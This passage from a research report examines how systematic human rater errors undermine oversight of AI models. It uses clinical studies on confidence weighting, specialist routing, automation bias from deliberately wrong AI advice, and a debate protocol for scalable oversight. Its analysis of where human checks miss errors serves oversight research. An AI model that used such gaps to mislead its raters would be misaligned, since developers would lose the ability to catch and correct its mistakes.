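The last column is directly relevant to raters. Students who reflected had the correct diagnosis among their options in about 70% of cases, but chose it in only about 60% of those. Thinking of the right diagnosis, or being shown it, doesn't help much if the person can't tell why it fits the patient better than the alternatives. A rater comparing two finished answers is in a similar position.

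Mamede's own experiments fit this explanation. In one, careful analysis made residents more accurate only on complex cases and students more accurate only on simple ones. People apparently benefit from reflection when they know enough to solve the case but haven't yet used that knowledge, though even then it may not be enough. According to *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, Li and colleagues found that reflection didn't always undo the effect of availability bias when residents diagnosed dengue fever.

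### Supplying the missing knowledge

If raters err because they lack knowledge, a developer could give it to them. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* lists trials of checklists that contain medical facts instead of advice on how to think. Cardiology fellows reading electrocardiograms averaged 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without one. Residents who examined patients' hearts improved from 46% to 51% with a checklist, but only if they could gather more information while using it. In real clinics, a checklist of possible diagnoses made no significant difference to primary care physicians.

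In a direct comparison, a checklist of questions about flaws in clinicians' thinking had no significant effect, while a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy. A meta-analysis of 26 studies, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, found that such aids produced small improvements overall.

For raters, the equivalent might be a page on the causes of one-sided chest pain and the signs that distinguish them. The booklet in Tausendfreund's osteoporosis study suggests that such a page can work for subjects with clear rules. The approach is less promising for skills that take years of practice, such as reading a scan. To choose the right subject for the page, someone would also have to suspect already that raters get chest pain wrong.

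### Weighting labels by confidence

UK AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to labels from confident raters. The extra weight helps if people are more confident when they are right. In a large study by Friedman and colleagues, internists, residents and medical students reported, on average, more confidence in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, though many were overconfident or underconfident in particular cases.

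The link between confidence and accuracy seems weakest among beginners. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe a study of 157 first-year students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance. In another study, 80 teams diagnosed simulated patients. Their accuracy ranged from 23% to 74%, while their confidence ranged only from 71% to 86%. Discussing the case reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not eliminate it.

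Even when confidence is informative on average, what counts for training is who is more confident on each case. Suppose 100 raters compare the two chest-pain answers and 38 choose correctly. A developer could weight each vote by the rater's stated confidence, c, or by its log odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). The second is the best rule for raters who err independently and whose confidence is accurate. It gives a rater who is 90% sure 2.6 times the weight of one who is 70% sure:

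| Confidence of the 38 who are right | Confidence of the 62 who are wrong | Correct answer's share, weighted by confidence | Correct answer's share, weighted by log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 38% | 38% |
| 90% | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| 70% | 90% | 32% | 19% |

Weighting reverses the result only if the raters who are right have, on average, at least 1.63 times the weight of the others (62/38). In the last row, weighting strengthens the error, and the most harmful rule there is the one that works best in the second row.

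The physicians in Frey's study were equally confident whether right or wrong, as in the first row. The breast pathologists were right more often when they felt confident, which is closer to the second row. But Litvinova's radiologists were more confident on mammograms where most of them agreed, including those that most of them got wrong, so the last row may describe the cases on which raters share an error. A developer who tested confidence weighting on a random sample could therefore see labels improve overall but get worse on the misleading cases.

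Asking unsure people to look again has a similar limit. In an experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, residents diagnosed cases quickly and could then choose which to review. They were more likely to review cases they had got wrong, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of the cases with errors, so accuracy hardly rose.

### Sending cases to specialists

A specialist can correct errors that generalists share, provided that the case reaches the specialist. Having specialists label everything would be expensive, so an obvious compromise is to consult them only when raters disagree. The next table shows what would happen if three raters judged each pair independently, with error rates taken from three of the Munich students' cases:

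| Case | One rater wrong | Raters disagree, so a specialist decides | All three wrong, so nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed heart valve | 3% | 9% | Less than 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 51% | 75% | 13% |
| Rapid heart rhythm | 82% | 44% | 55% |

Disagreement among raters is a good signal for cases that divide people, but raters usually agree on the wrong answer in the most misleading cases, so disagreement doesn't flag those cases and the specialist never sees them.

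Suppose a dataset has 9,000 pairs as easy as the heart valve example and 1,000 as misleading as the heart rhythm example. The specialists would receive about 1,230 pairs, and nearly two thirds would be easy ones that a majority vote would almost always have got right. If a specialist's label costs 20 times as much as a rater's, this adds about 80% to the cost of the original 30,000 labels. About 550 misleading pairs would still have the wrong label because the raters all agreed on it. Sending all 1,000 misleading pairs straight to specialists would cost less and catch far more errors, but the developer would need to know which pairs were misleading. A small checked set that shows which subjects raters do badly in could save more than it costs.

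Specialists can make mistakes and still provide useful labels. Cardiologists misread a quarter of electrocardiograms, but a model can learn the right order through standard training from labels that are right three times in four, as long as the mistakes are spread over many tracings. If specialists tend to misread the same tracings, adding more of them won't help, as with the thicker melanomas that most pathologists graded too low.

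A rater's specialty also has to match the question, since Frey's physicians made errors outside their own fields. Experience can introduce biases too: Sherbino and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced physicians tended to favour a wrong diagnosis if its features appeared early in the case. If the AI model knows more than any available specialist, as UK AISI assumes in its version of the problem, a developer will need another source of help.

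### When an AI model gives wrong advice

The most readily available source of expertise is another AI model, which could advise the rater. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of what happens when such advice is wrong. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases:

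| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If the advice on the three cases without errors helped both groups equally, the loss on the three with errors was about twice the average. Participants could choose whether to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group used it.

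The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI. Some other studies do make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. It adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

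Experience offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
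|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If one AI assistant advises everyone who labels preferences, raters who would have made different mistakes on their own may all make the assistant's mistake. If nine raters chose between two answers with the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time when the advice was right and 2% of the time when it was wrong. The raters' confidence might not reveal the problem either. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students were less accurate with misleading AI explanations than with none, and their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right.

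These experiments planted far more errors than a good model would make, and deference may be weaker in ordinary work. In a trial with real patients, described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes whether the physicians had received the chatbot's help, which suggests the physicians weren't copying its assessments. People can also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

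### Dividing the work between people and AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested another arrangement, using people's judgments only where an AI model was unsure. People and the model separately judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The model searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was its most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched that verdict.

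The AI model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. A majority vote, taken among five or six raters on average, was right on 80.6%. If five raters had each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of one another, their majority vote would have been right on about 90%, so the real raters' mistakes must have clustered on certain sentences.

On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict on these sentences and the model's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, because the team chose the threshold on the same sentences it used to measure accuracy.

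This method has the same problem as routing by disagreement, because repeated judgments can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Based on the published figures, the model made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident, so no person would have checked them.

Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters some of the AI model's work on the unsure sentences. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and only one of the nine kinds of help improved on that significantly. Raters given this help saw the model's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, and were right 73.3% of the time. When the model's verdict was right, the help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, it did no harm (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when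 the model was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

That pattern matches the results of medical checklist trials. Quotations give raters facts they lack and let them draw their own conclusions. Showing two opposing arguments from the model neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them. The text was very long, and the team hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

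Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% with a majority vote among raters who saw the quotations. Practice may explain part of that gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of individual unaided raters had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their majority vote with the AI model's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether its assistance still helps raters as they gain experience.

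The reference standard in these experiments was the judgment of other, high-quality human raters, who may have shared some popular misconceptions.

### An audit of shared mistakes

A second judge is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this before they adopt an AI model. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without help, the model diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. Amoei and colleagues illustrate the method with invented results for 1,000 cases:

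| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of the cases and the model on 7.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. Both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital can't count on the model to catch clinicians' mistakes as often as its accuracy suggests.

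A clinician and a model can be wrong on the same cases because those cases are hard, even if they don't reason alike. Suppose a fifth of the cases are hard, and clinicians get 30% of those wrong and the model 22.5%, while on the rest the rates are 4.4% and 3.75%. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both will be wrong on 1.5% of all cases. If difficulty is the cause, a more skilled third judge could help. But if the model learned a misconception from human text, other models trained on the same text may share it.

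Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. Few hospitals could apply this rule reliably, because a model passes only if the audit's estimate is precise enough to rule out a higher overlap. At the error rates above, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

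Under the proposal, a second clinician independently judges each case where the first clinician and the model disagree. In the example, a second clinician who was always right in these cases would cut the clinicians' error rate from 9.5% to 1.5%. But clinicians share errors. If the second clinician repeated 60% of the first clinician's mistakes in these cases and made no others, the rate would be 6.3%.

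The audit measures people and the model separately, but overlap can grow once they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a clinician and a model each listed possible diagnoses. The model included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the model's, and hospitals to repeat the audit after every major update.

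A developer could run the same audit on raters and an AI model that labels answers. The audit would be most informative if the model had learned from human preference labels, because the model might then repeat the raters' mistakes. This proposal is untested, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases.

### Arguments that survive a few wrong answers

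All these remedies try to make people's answers more accurate. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI instead asks how to reach safe conclusions when people are systematically wrong on some questions and nobody knows which. Irving starts from debate, a proposed method in which two AI models argue about a claim too complex for a person to check. The argument narrows to simpler questions that people answer.

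Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. In a debate, one model, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. Irving lets Bob name a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the human answer with anything he likes. If both models play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of human errors up to that size.

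In the chest-pain example, Alice might argue that an answer diagnosing a pulled muscle is safe. If her case rests on people's opinions of what the symptoms suggest, Bob can strike out those opinions and win. If she instead defends the answer that recommends an X-ray, Bob can strike out the same opinions, but she may still win by using questions that people answer reliably, such as what a medical guideline recommends for these symptoms.

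Bob can't list every question he rejects, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate. During the debate, the copy decides whether to reject each question, and a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. The copy would have to anticipate a lot, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

The fraction of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer a debate towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume or measure how often people get those wrong.

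Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asks how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answer. He also suspects the proposal may give Bob too much power. The questions relevant to any one claim may be such a small share of all questions that Bob can reject every one of them, so Alice can't win even when she is right. For example, if questions about one-sided chest pain were 0.3% of the total and ε were 1%, Bob could reject them all and still have most of his allowance left.

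Irving replies that developers could sometimes estimate ε by paying for better answers from larger teams with more expertise and time. This amounts to building a checked set, which would still contain the errors those experts share. When developers can't estimate ε this way, he would raise it until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He concedes that this chooses the value for practicality rather than safety.

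The clinical evidence suggests that ε may not be small on hard subjects. At least one of the eight Munich cases misled most of the students. The researchers didn't choose those cases to be typical, but if one in eight questions in some field were as misleading, Bob could reject an eighth of all questions in that field, and perhaps few arguments would survive.
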